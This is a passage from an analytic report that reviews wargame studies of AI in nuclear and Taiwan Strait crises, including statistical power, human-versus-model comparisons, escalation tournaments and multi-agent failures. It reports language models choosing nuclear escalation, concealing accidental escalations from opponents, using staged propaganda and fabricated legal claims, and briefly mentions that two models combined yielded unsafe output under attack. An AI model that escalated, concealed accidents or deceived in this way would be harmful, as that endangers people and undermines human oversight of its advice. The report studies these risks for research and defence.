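The other five results are weak evidence too, because the study could have found only a very large effect. Suppose players rate the risk of nuclear escalation on a six-point scale, as they did here, and the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of one point. With groups of 14 and 15, the difference between the two averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of:

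√(1/14 + 1/15) = 0.37 points

A difference counts as significant if it exceeds about 2.05 times this figure, or 0.76 points. A real effect of exactly 0.76 would pass that test only half the time, because chance would push the observed difference below the line as often as above it. To pass in 80 percent of experiments, the usual standard for reliable detection, the effect has to be about 0.32 points larger:

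0.76 + 0.32 = 1.08 points, or about one standard deviation

An effect of that size would put the average player in one group above roughly 86 percent of the players in the other. Few things in a briefing packet change experts' judgement that much. If uncertainty about Purple's AI raised the ratings by half a standard deviation, it would matter a good deal in a real crisis, but a study of this size would fail to detect the effect about three times in four. Detecting it reliably would take about 64 players in each group.

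Even this calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the players as independent. They discussed the crisis in groups in separate rooms, where one persuasive player could have influenced everyone else. If there were four rooms across the two exercises, and differences between rooms accounted for a fifth of the variation in answers, the 29 players would provide about as much information as 13 independent ones.

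CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations and more players from outside the United States. Small samples are normal in this field. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* reports that most self-described analytic wargames its authors reviewed did not adequately quantify statistical significance or run enough control games.

The design also can't support CSIS's conclusion that AI "does not pose risks on its own", because both groups faced a rival with AI. Testing whether AI makes a crisis more dangerous would require a third group that faces a Purple without AI, which CSIS lists as future work.

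### Whether to let an AI weapon fire

The Hoover Institution at Stanford University put the AI on the players' own side. Its scenario, set in 2026, begins when the United States promises Taiwan new missiles. China responds with exercises that resemble an invasion, and the United States sends an aircraft carrier and its escorts towards the Taiwan Strait. Small boats of the Chinese maritime militia crowd the American ships, whose crews struggle to keep track of everything around them. When a damaged destroyer tries to return to port, militiamen fire light weapons at a helicopter bringing it extra guards, but hit nobody.

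The players are deputy heads of American departments and agencies. They advise the president on whether to switch on a new AI system that links the defences of all the ships, chooses targets, and fires either by itself or after human approval. According to the briefing, full autonomy will make the defences 25 to 30 percent more effective. The researchers told some teams that the system had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time in tests, and told others 95 to 99 percent. They also varied whether the crew had basic or thorough training.

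*Human vs. Machine* found that neither difference had a detectable effect on the human teams' advice. This is surprising because the worse system makes at least three times as many mistakes. Perhaps the players had firm views about autonomous weapons before they read the figure. But the small sample again limits the conclusion. If half of the 48 teams read each figure, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 40 percentage points or more in how often the two groups chose a given option.

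The second move takes place three days later. Regardless of the team's advice, the president has switched the system on, and it has fired on the militia boats and killed many Chinese fishermen. Some teams then read that China has claimed the seas around Taiwan as its internal waters and is taking control of the airspace. Others read that China has condemned the attack but withdrawn its boats from around the carrier. Which version the human teams read did change what they recommended. A model of the strait could reflect this effect by making Blue's reaction coefficient depend on Red's apparent aims as well as Red's posture level.

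Of the teams that chose aggressive options in the first move, 94 percent did so again in the second, compared with 65 percent of those that began with restraint. The 65 percent figure depends on a broad definition of aggression. The researchers classed 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including gathering intelligence, and only diplomacy and economic incentives as easing the crisis. They call the classification subjective and use it only to compare groups of players.

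Keating took part in a later session, in autumn 2025, in which American congressional staff and China specialists played the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission. They had a similar system that had been 95 percent accurate in tests. Every group kept the system under human approval, however dangerous the crisis became. A few days later in the scenario, it fired on an American ship anyway and killed people on board.

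Keating writes that his team had not been cautious enough. But the malfunction was scripted, and every team has an accident whichever setting it chooses, so the game can't show whether human approval works or how the settings compare. The useful result is the players' choice of setting, although the players were Americans in a quiet conference room deciding what Chinese generals would do.

Hoover's result also seems to conflict with RAND's game, in which players loosened or tightened autonomy to send signals. This is possibly because Hoover's players had to make one decision covering every weapon in a naval force, while RAND's players had many systems and could risk more autonomy on some than on others. A strait game could test this by letting players set autonomy separately for surveillance drones, escort ships and weapons.

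### Language models in the same chair

The Hoover researchers also had three of OpenAI's language models play the scenario. In each game, a single model received the briefing and descriptions of six players, wrote about 1,050 words of discussion among those players for each move, and then chose the team's actions. Each model played 80 games. The human teams and the simulated ones never played against each other.

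The conference version of *Human vs. Machine* has 107 human players, and a later version has 214. The later version mentions "the first 107 human players", so it evidently includes the original players and a second batch.

| | Conference version (2024) | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 107 in 21 teams | 214 in 48 teams |
| Actions on which GPT-3.5 matched the human teams | 13 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
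| Actions on which GPT-4 matched them | 8 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
| Actions on which GPT-4o matched them | Not tested | 9 of 21 |
| Did the weapon's stated accuracy affect the models? | Yes, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | No |
| Did crew training affect the models? | No | Yes, GPT-3.5 only |

The answers in the last two rows changed even though both versions give the same figures for the differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers probably analysed the same model runs in a new way, so neither answer deserves much weight.

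A "match" here means that the researchers found no significant difference in how often people and the model chose an action. If half the teams choose an action, comparing 48 human teams with 80 simulated games will reliably detect only gaps of about 26 percentage points or more, so some matches may hide large differences. Even so, the two more capable models matched people on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did.

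All three models were more likely than the human players to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets while a human decided whether to fire. GPT-3.5 was the most aggressive, ordering fire on Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than either of the others.

Instructions sometimes worked against their purpose. The president's instructions were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding them to the briefing raised the rate at which GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels by 17 points. GPT-4 didn't fire more often, but it became 24 points less likely to choose each of two options for holding fire. The models may have given the most weight to the first instruction. A team that writes instructions for Blue's adviser should therefore run the game with the priorities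 listed in more than one order.

The researchers describe a "farcical harmony" in the simulated discussions. Each character made a short statement, usually agreed with the others and rarely spoke again. Describing all six as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what the team did. Yet in Hogan and Brennen's game, armed conflict was far more common between hawks than between doves. Their instructions gave each leader goals, while Hoover's described personalities. A designer who wants a hawkish simulated headquarters should therefore probably give it hawkish goals.

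These three models are several generations old. The researchers expected more capable models to produce better discussions, so a team would have to repeat the comparison with whichever model it plans to use.

#### An AI council against a human one

In December 2023, George Mason University's National Security Institute adapted Hoover's scenario to see what would happen if a language model advised the president in place of a human council (Jaffer and Jones, *Artificial Instinct*, 2024). Nine people, including former officials, played the deputies of the National Security Council, and GPT-4 separately played the same nine roles. Each council faced its own version of the crisis, and a human team playing China responded to both.

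| Turn | Human council | GPT-4 council |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chinese vessels surround a stranded US destroyer | Reach the ship, with lethal force if necessary | Use force only if directly threatened, and seek high-level talks |
| 2. China threatens trade routes, and Taiwan suffers cyberattacks | Prepare to escort merchant ships, and attack China's jamming by cyber means | Strengthen Taiwan's cyber defences, and place sanctions on some commanders |
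| 3. China stops electronics exports, and its troops gather near two Taiwanese islands | Impose massive sanctions, and promise to defend the main island | Condemn China, raise military readiness and limit the economic damage |
| Outcome | China backs down | China invades the two islands and prepares to invade Taiwan |

GPT-4 was the more cautious player throughout, unlike the language models in Kenneth Payne's tournament, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulations. But the China team concluded from this caution that GPT-4's council did not want to fight, and attacked. The human council had privately decided not to defend the two small islands at all. GPT-4's council did recommend preparing a rapid response there, but only in the last turn, too late to change the China team's mind.

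This is a problem for the strait model, in which Red always raises its posture when Blue does. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted such spirals with crises in which weakness invites attack. The model can represent the second kind by giving Red a negative reaction coefficient. Suppose Red's posture is 6 minus half of Blue's, while Blue follows its usual rule. With a Blue coefficient of 0.8, both sides settle at about 4. If Blue cuts its coefficient to 0.3, Blue settles at 2.4, but Red rises to 4.8. The restraint that would stop a spiral makes this Red more aggressive, and Blue's planners may not know which kind of Red they face.

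Each council played only once, so the results can't show which kind of crisis is more realistic. The same team of Americans played China against both councils and overheard some of the human council's discussions. Jaffer and Jones also warn that a different prompt could have made GPT-4 more or less aggressive.

GPT-4 ranked protecting American service members first throughout the game, even after the destroyer was safe, while the human players moved on to keeping the strait open. An AI adviser that did this could keep a commander focused on a problem that had already been solved. GPT-4 also suggested several things the players had not thought of, such as evacuation plans and a campaign against Chinese propaganda. The players said afterwards that they would have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if their staff or an AI assistant had raised them during the game. Such statements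 are weaker evidence than observed behavior, so the next step would be to give players an AI assistant during the game.

### Playing against software

In the same institute's Arctic game in November 2025, ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, under naval escort, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Each turn, the NATO players had thirty minutes to reach a majority decision. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, though individual countries could still act.

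The AI could find an opponent's weak points. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, stopped exports of Arctic oil and released staged video that made Norway look like the aggressor. The NATO players then split between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument. Some also felt constant pressure because the AI replied so quickly. This suggests that software could speed up a crisis without controlling any weapons, by keeping a slower alliance constantly behind.

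The AI changed its methods to suit NATO's moves, but some players thought it raised the pressure whatever they did. The National Security Institute traces this to the AI's instructions, which gave each Russian institution a weight in the decision. A NATO attack, for example, raised the defence ministry's weight by only 0.1. In the strait model's terms, this Russia had a reaction coefficient close to zero and a posture that rose by itself. Playing against it, like playing against a scripted opponent, could teach researchers how people cope with pressure but very little about feedback.

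The AI opponent never made a nuclear threat, and experts on Russia found it more logical and measured than the Kremlin. This caution may also have come from its instructions, because its scoring system subtracted points for escalation. Its behaviour is therefore poor evidence about whether language models are cautious by nature.

Some of its moves were based on factual errors. It declared a safety zone under an international convention that does not provide for such zones, and it offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas that Russia does not sell to Poland. A gamemaster checked each move, but only for obvious errors. The Latvian attaché noticed the mistake about the convention during play. In a game with software on both sides, Blue's system might have accepted the zone as real and planned around it.

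### The game that is missing

None of these games gave human teams on both sides a live AI adviser. In RAND's scenario and a South China Sea game described by Breaking Defense, every country's forces used AI to run machines in the field. In the South China Sea game, the United States and China both deployed large numbers of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft, many of them under AI control. In the games with real language models, the model replaced a council or an enemy government, so no commander had to decide whether to believe it.

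Jaffer and Jones propose a game in which two human councils play against each other and only one has an AI assistant. That would measure an adviser's effect on one side. The 2023 game included a version without advisers, between the human council and the human China team, but it was played only once. To test whether two advisers make each other's advice worse, researchers would need to play all four combinations of advised and unadvised sides many times, as with the delegation settings in the strait.

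## Results from games with language models on both sides

Games played entirely by language models let AI systems react to each other. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early version in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models the researchers tested escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. In rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

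Those models date from 2023. Because one model played every country, the game also couldn't show what happens when rivals rely on different systems.

### A nuclear tournament between three models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other. The two sides in each game were invented nuclear powers, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

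Each turn has three steps. The model first assesses the situation, including how credible the opponent's statements are. It then forecasts the opponent's next move. Finally, it publicly signals what it will do and privately chooses an action, which may differ from the signal. Both sides complete these steps simultaneously, so neither sees the other's signal before acting.

The actions form a 30-rung ladder that Payne adapted from Kahn's. The models receive a description of each rung but not its score. The scores run from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and other cities. All-out conventional war scores 100, and a first nuclear strike on a military target scores 450.

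| Share of each model's 14 games in which it reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or higher (nuclear signalling) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or higher (tactical nuclear use) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or higher (strategic nuclear threat) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000 (strategic nuclear war) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 or higher in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

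The 95 percent figure is best read as an upper limit on how often a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon. It covers every rung from 450 up, including 850 and 950, which are threats against cities rather than strikes. Three times, a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The figures also count actions as they stood after any accident changed them. GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one game and 725 in another, and accidents turned both into all-out nuclear war (1,000). Only Gemini chose 1,000 deliberately, and it did so once.

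Payne built these accidents into the game. Whenever a side chose nuclear signalling or anything higher, its action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of jumping one to three rungs. Only that side learned that the jump was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its opponent about one, although the prompts invited the models to consider doing so. In their written assessments, the opponents treated the accidents as signs of an aggressive character. A team running the strait game should therefore record whether Blue's software ever suggests telephoning Red to explain a malfunction.

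The models issued 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 77 of them. In roughly 650 choices, no model chose any of the ladder's eight conciliatory rungs. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions.

The rules explain part of that. Each turn, the side with the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game. A side that makes a concession therefore loses ground unless its opponent concedes even more. The scoring leaves out benefits that a real government might gain from a concession, such as an ally's support or a quiet border.

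### How a deadline reversed the results

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models knew that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that whoever held more territory at that point would win. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
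| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 signalled and showed restraint in games without a deadline, and lost territory to its opponents. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply when it was about to lose. In one 12-turn standoff, Claude was about one point short of victory on turn 11 and assessed GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated to 850 and won.

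If deadlines made no difference, a change in wins as large as GPT-5.2's would still occur by chance about 6 percent of the time in so few games. The change in its behaviour is harder to attribute to chance: it reached 450 in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one, a split that would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

It is less certain that the deadline itself was responsible, because the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. In one, the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation", and in another, defeat will destroy the government. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the stakes. He also reports that GPT-5.2 backed down in earlier rounds of the annihilation scenario, when no deadline was enforced. This suggests that the deadline was responsible, but those rounds are not among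 the 21 games.

These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to predict how a pair of systems will behave from separate tests. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without deadlines but lost all three with deadlines, so a tester who had watched both models only in games without deadlines would have expected the wrong winner once deadlines were added. Playing a model against itself is not a reliable guide either. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, GPT-5.2 never went above 125 against itself. The same scenario reached 575 when it played Claude, although GPT-5.2 stayed at or below 250.

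The strait model can show how much a deadline on one side might matter. Suppose both sides have reaction coefficients of 0.8 and have settled at level 5. Blue's government then announces that it will settle the dispute before an election, and Blue's coefficient rises to 1.3. Blue goes to level 7.5 the next day and passes level 10 on the third day. Blue would have found the pair stable in every test it ran without a deadline in the briefing.

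In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested how knowing when a game must end affects play, without changing the stakes. Two players repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ends the game. For each player, the outcomes from best to worst are attacking while the other does nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Every game stopped after ten rounds at most. War broke out in 65 percent of the 80 games in which the players didn't know about this limit, and in all 80 games in which they did.

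Three-quarters of the wars in games with a known end began in the first round, and the models often wrote out the reason. In round 10, the last round, there is no future cooperation to protect, so attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. A player who expects an attack in round 10 has nothing to gain by holding back in round 9, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. In Payne's tournament, by contrast, half of the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the deadline. A known end date in the strait scenario could therefore lead to shooting on the first day or delay it until the last.

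Models also behaved differently with three players instead of two. War broke out in 81 percent of the three-player games, which fits the earlier point that three sides can be unstable even when every pair is stable.

These results also suggest that a model's aggression in one game doesn't predict its aggression in another. In Chupilkin's games GPT-5 was the most warlike model and Claude Sonnet the least, roughly the reverse of Payne's games without deadlines. The two studies used different versions of the models, which may explain some of the difference. But even within Chupilkin's experiment, Sonnet went from no wars in 20 two-player games to 20 wars in 20 games when the players knew when the game would end.

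### Games that ended peacefully

League and Dawson, writing for War on the Rocks in September 2026, described language models that did find ways out of a crisis. Their game has two nuclear-armed states, also called Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The models could make any move and set their own goals. They avoided war, although they carried out nuclear tests as demonstrations. When the researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the models avoided war again, this time without the tests.

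Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear strikes. They suggest that models escalate because of the goals a game gives them, rather than because of a general tendency to escalate. They also say that a few runs of each version can't settle the question, especially as their game differed from Payne's in two ways at once. It set no goals at first, and it let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

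### Why the models escalate

#### The text they learned from

League and Dawson were challenging an explanation from Panda and Reddie's *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). Panda and Reddie, who regard all-AI games as evidence about models rather than people, argue that language models learned strategy from an unbalanced literature. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Far fewer authors have written about how to keep a conventional war from turning nuclear, or how to end a nuclear war after limited nuclear use.

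The best support for a link to training comes from an experiment that compared prompts in different languages. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise an invented country in the final round of a contest. Only that country has nuclear weapons, and launching them guarantees victory. The prompt says the country's leaders expect to win and doesn't mention civilians or ethics. In a version where the country would win without a launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended one in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese runs.

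A translation error could have caused that gap, so Touchent also kept the prompt in English and changed only the language in which the model had to reason. The model launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. The rules, the goal and the options were identical, so the difference must come from what the model had learned to associate with each language. It mentioned moral costs and the loss of millions of lives more often when it reasoned in Japanese.

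Gemini Pro 3.1 launched less often in Japanese than in English, but it launched every time in French and Portuguese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

Later stages of training matter too. According to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), the most escalatory of the five models in the 2024 game was the only one not trained on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Payne suspects that this training made GPT-5.2 restrained, and that it set a high threshold for escalation which the model could still cross when faced with certain defeat. He can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training records.

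#### The goals and rules of the game

Training alone can't explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently across the three experiments that included it. The third, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked them to recommend one of five options to a named country. No option earned points, and the models had no opponent.

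| What GPT-5.2 faced | Nuclear use, as the researchers counted it |
|---|---|
| Payne's games without a deadline | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne's games with a deadline | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent's final round, in which a launch guarantees victory | 93 to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues' single questions, with nothing to win | Under 2% of answers |

Each game in Payne's tournament contains many decisions, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the difference in units cannot explain a range from under 2 percent to nearly 100 percent. The results depended heavily on what the model could win and whether nuclear weapons would win it. This fits League and Dawson's suggestion, as well as Hogan and Brennen's results with hawks and doves.

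#### The menu

A long list of violent options could also push models towards violence. But in League and Dawson's last version, models wrote their own moves and still used nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues' results also suggest that offering nuclear options isn't enough to make models use them. One of their five options was to use nuclear weapons and another was to threaten to, so a model that picked at random would have chosen each in 20 percent of answers. The models used nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers and threatened to in 8 to 22 percent.

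Jensen and colleagues also repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all the topics in the test, they proposed 40 alternatives, mostly combinations of the listed options or versions with conditions attached, such as diplomacy with a force held in reserve. Only one alternative involved nuclear weapons. A fixed list of options may therefore exclude the conditional offers that matter most in a negotiation, even if it isn't what makes models choose nuclear weapons.

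#### The name of the country

Jensen and colleagues found that a model's advice also depends on which country it is advising, an effect that games with invented countries can't detect. Models advising North Korea chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers on average, compared with about 10 percent when advising the United States in the same situations. Some of this difference may be realistic, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. But a team that renamed Blue and Red after real states in the strait game would unintentionally give the two sides different reaction coefficients, even if the same model advised both.

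### An experiment to separate the explanations

No published game has varied these causes one at a time. A team could do it in the strait by changing three things independently:

| Change to the game | Versions | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | None, or "resolve the dispute on your terms" | Shooting becomes rare when neither side has a goal, in every model |
| Deadline | None, or the game ends on day 14 | Shooting rises with the deadline, although the stakes stay the same |
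| Moves | Free text, or a menu | Shooting rises with the menu, even when neither side has a goal |

Combining them gives eight versions (2 × 2 × 2). Both sides would get the same version, and blind raters would place the free-text moves on the posture scale. The scoring also has to be neutral, because if a higher posture automatically won territory, as in Payne's game, even the versions without a stated goal would contain a goal.

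With 100 runs of each version, the team would play 800 games. Each change splits the games into two groups of 400, which is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 percentage points. An interaction between two changes, such as a goal and a deadline, would have to be about 20 points to show up reliably in 800 games.

The effect of training text has to be tested differently, because nobody can remove Schelling and Kahn from a finished commercial model. The team could make three copies of a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It would train one copy further on accounts of negotiated settlements, another on the same amount of writing about deterrence, and the last on unrelated text. All three would then play the eight versions. If Panda and Reddie are right, the copy trained on settlements should shoot less often than the other two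 under the same rules. If League and Dawson are right, all three should behave much alike, and the goal should account for most of the variation in behaviour.

The most likely result is that training determines how readily a model escalates, and the game determines whether escalation is an advantage. Touchent's figures already fit this pattern, since changing the language had a large effect on Claude when the launch was unnecessary but very little on Claude Sonnet when a launch was the only way to win.

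### What users can do to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried simple remedies for escalation in a partial rerun of the 2024 eight-country game. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, and the scenario that starts without a conflict. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

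| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unintended reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | −57% |

The temperature setting controls how random a model's wording is. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, so it makes fewer unusual choices, which in this game were often violent. A 50-word summary of research on escalation had much less effect, lowering the score by about 8 percent. The countries took about six nuclear actions in ten simulations with the original instructions, and none with the instruction to think about de-escalation.

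These are large effects for changes that anyone can make, and Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They tested one small model with ten simulations per version, and tension still rose during the game under every remedy. Their score also doesn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that surrendered on the first day would score well.

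The remedies also applied to all eight countries at once, whereas Blue can write only its own instructions, not Red's. GPT-5.2 lost more games than it won when there were no deadlines, which shows that a restrained player can lose to an unrestrained opponent. To learn what happens when only one side has the de-escalation instruction, a team would have to test it in the same four combinations as the delegation settings.

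Small changes in wording can also make models more likely to escalate. In Touchent's experiment, a seemingly harmless instruction to write all analysis in English raised Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. Hoover's list of presidential priorities had a similar effect on GPT-3.5. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, nuclear choices rose significantly in three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. A headquarters should therefore test its exact instructions, even if the wording seems sensible.

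War also became less common when Chupilkin let the two players exchange public messages, breaking out in 42.5 percent of games instead of 65 percent, although nothing bound the players to keep their word. One GPT-5 player proposed that each side announce any attack a round in advance, so that neither had to fear a surprise. The benefit was greatest for GPT-5 Mini, whose war rate fell by 45 percentage points. Claude Sonnet had no wars without messages, so its rate could not fall. These results make messages between headquarters worth including in the strait game, though they help only with what players choose to say. In Payne's tournament, players said nothing to each other about accidents.

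### Leaders rather than advisers

In most of these games the model is the country's leader, so no commander can refuse its advice. The strait model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each side's software recommends a reaction of 1.1 levels for every level it detects, while commanders who reject the advice react by 0.5. If the software decides everything, the game passes level 10 on day 8. If commanders accept the advice half the time, the average reaction is 0.8, and the postures settle at about 5. The climb becomes unlimited only if they accept it more than about 83 percent of the time, which raises the average reaction above 1. An all-AI game is equivalent to commanders accepting the advice every time, so it is a worst case if commanders are calmer than their software, but not if they are more aggressive.

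Jensen and colleagues cast their models as advisers, as did Touchent, but each model answered a single question, with no commander to persuade and no opponent who would react to the answer. In Jensen and colleagues' study, asking the same question again often changed the advice, and all five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts.

Asking a model a single question also doesn't show how its choices change as a crisis goes on. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the briefings and menus of actions that students had used in classroom simulations. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of cases in the first round, but in only 16 to 33 percent in the second. All six also chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first, yet their written reasons were mostly about stability,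 cooperation and reducing risk. An officer who judged the advice by its tone might not notice that the recommended actions had become more severe.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, observed a similar drift in 90 simulated crises with three models. On a scale of simulated civilian casualties, the average harm the models accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.9 for Gemini 2.5. Neither experiment shows whether the models became harsher because they had played longer or because the crisis had worsened. A team could check by giving a fresh model the situation from a late turn and comparing its choice with that of the model that had played from the start.

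Newer models have since replaced all of those in Payne's tournament, as he expected. Payne published his code, as did Rivera and colleagues, so a team can repeat either game with the models it plans to use and add a human commander who sees each recommendation before it takes effect.

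## Searching for behaviour nobody designed, and how much a set of runs can show

A team that repeats these games with its own models will probably see some crises escalate. It then has to work out whether one side's software was aggressive or the escalation came from the interaction between the two systems, and whether it happened often enough to support a conclusion.

### A test for emergent behaviour

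Behaviour is emergent if it appears when the two systems interact, neither system shows it alone, and no rule or instruction in either calls for it. This definition is stricter than common usage, since people tend to call any surprising behaviour emergent, and researchers can check whether a behaviour meets it.

"Alone" needs a precise meaning. If a scripted Red climbs from level 1 to level 9, Blue's software will climb after it, but the script's author will have caused that climb. A fairer test holds Red steady at each level in turn. With a reaction coefficient of 1.1, Blue's software would recommend opening fire on a Red held at level 9 (1.1 × 9 + 1 = 10.9), so opening fire would not in itself count as emergent. The climb from a quiet start would count, because Blue stops climbing whenever Red stays at one level.

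The last condition excludes escalation that somebody wrote into the software. If Blue's rules raise its response by one level for every day that militia boats stay in the strait, a long enough stay will lead to shooting by design. A language model has no rulebook to inspect, so a team has to read its instructions and rely more on how it behaves against steady opponents.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives an unusually clear example of group behaviour nobody designed. Groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete, and each agent chose where to send its request. Each agent's prompt contained a number, which was the same for all nine members of a group in one condition and varied within the group in the other. Both conditions used the same set of prompts, grouped differently. In one model, 160 of 216 requests went to the first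 option with common numbers and 158 with different numbers. Yet none of the 24 groups with common numbers finished all eight jobs, compared with nine of the 24 with different numbers. Agents that saw the same number probably tended to choose alike when finishing the jobs required them to split up. Studying the agents one at a time would not have revealed this, because individually they did almost the same thing in both conditions.

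Emergent behaviour can also be welcome, such as a truce that neither side's software had instructions to seek. A search should record those cases too, since Blue might want to make them more likely.

### Why tests of each system do not predict the pair

Red's software is secret, and even a stolen copy would soon be out of date. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that many assume a system stays the same until somebody announces a change. This assumption fails for software that stores information from earlier work. If Blue's system passes its guesses about Red from one watch to the next for a month, it may no longer give the advice it gave in the tests, even though its version number hasn't changed.

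People's behaviour also changes. Officers who have dismissed forty false alarms in a row will treat the forty-first differently from the first, and Red's commanders may learn which manoeuvres make Blue's software overreact.

Richard and colleagues also point out that engineers normally fix the connection between two components in a specification, which testers can then check. The output one AI agent sends another isn't fixed in this way, and the receiving agent has to interpret it. They cite an experiment in which a malicious user got unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. That user was deliberately exploiting the combination, so the figure doesn't measure how often two headquarters would go wrong by accident. But it shows that a combined system can fail often even when each part rarely fails alone.

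Small differences in timing can decide the outcome, even when the software, the people and the number of errors are the same. Consider the pair of systems that ignore each other below level 2 and otherwise have coefficients of 1.1. Suppose both are at level 1 and two minor false alarms each raise Blue by half a level for one day. If the alarms fall on different days, Blue reaches 1.5 twice and Red does not respond. If they fall on the same day, Blue reaches level 2, Red responds, and the two sides are shooting within a week.

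Some failures also need many rounds to develop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting all the agents in a controlled environment and letting them interact repeatedly, because question-and-answer tests generally miss such failures. Blue can do this with its own agents but has to use stand-ins for Red's.

### Evidence from AI agents outside the military

Two recent studies compared groups of AI agents with a single agent doing the same work.

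#### Separate agents for separate users

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied situations in which people share something scarce and each send an AI agent to deal with it. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers rushing to get their changes into a release, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and friends placing a group order or booking. In each scenario, they compared one agent serving everybody with a team that had a separate agent for each user. They tested up to five models in each setting, usually with 20 runs of each scenario and arrangement.

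The separate agents did worse in all four settings. These are the averages for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could send each other messages:

| Setting | Measure | One shared agent | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

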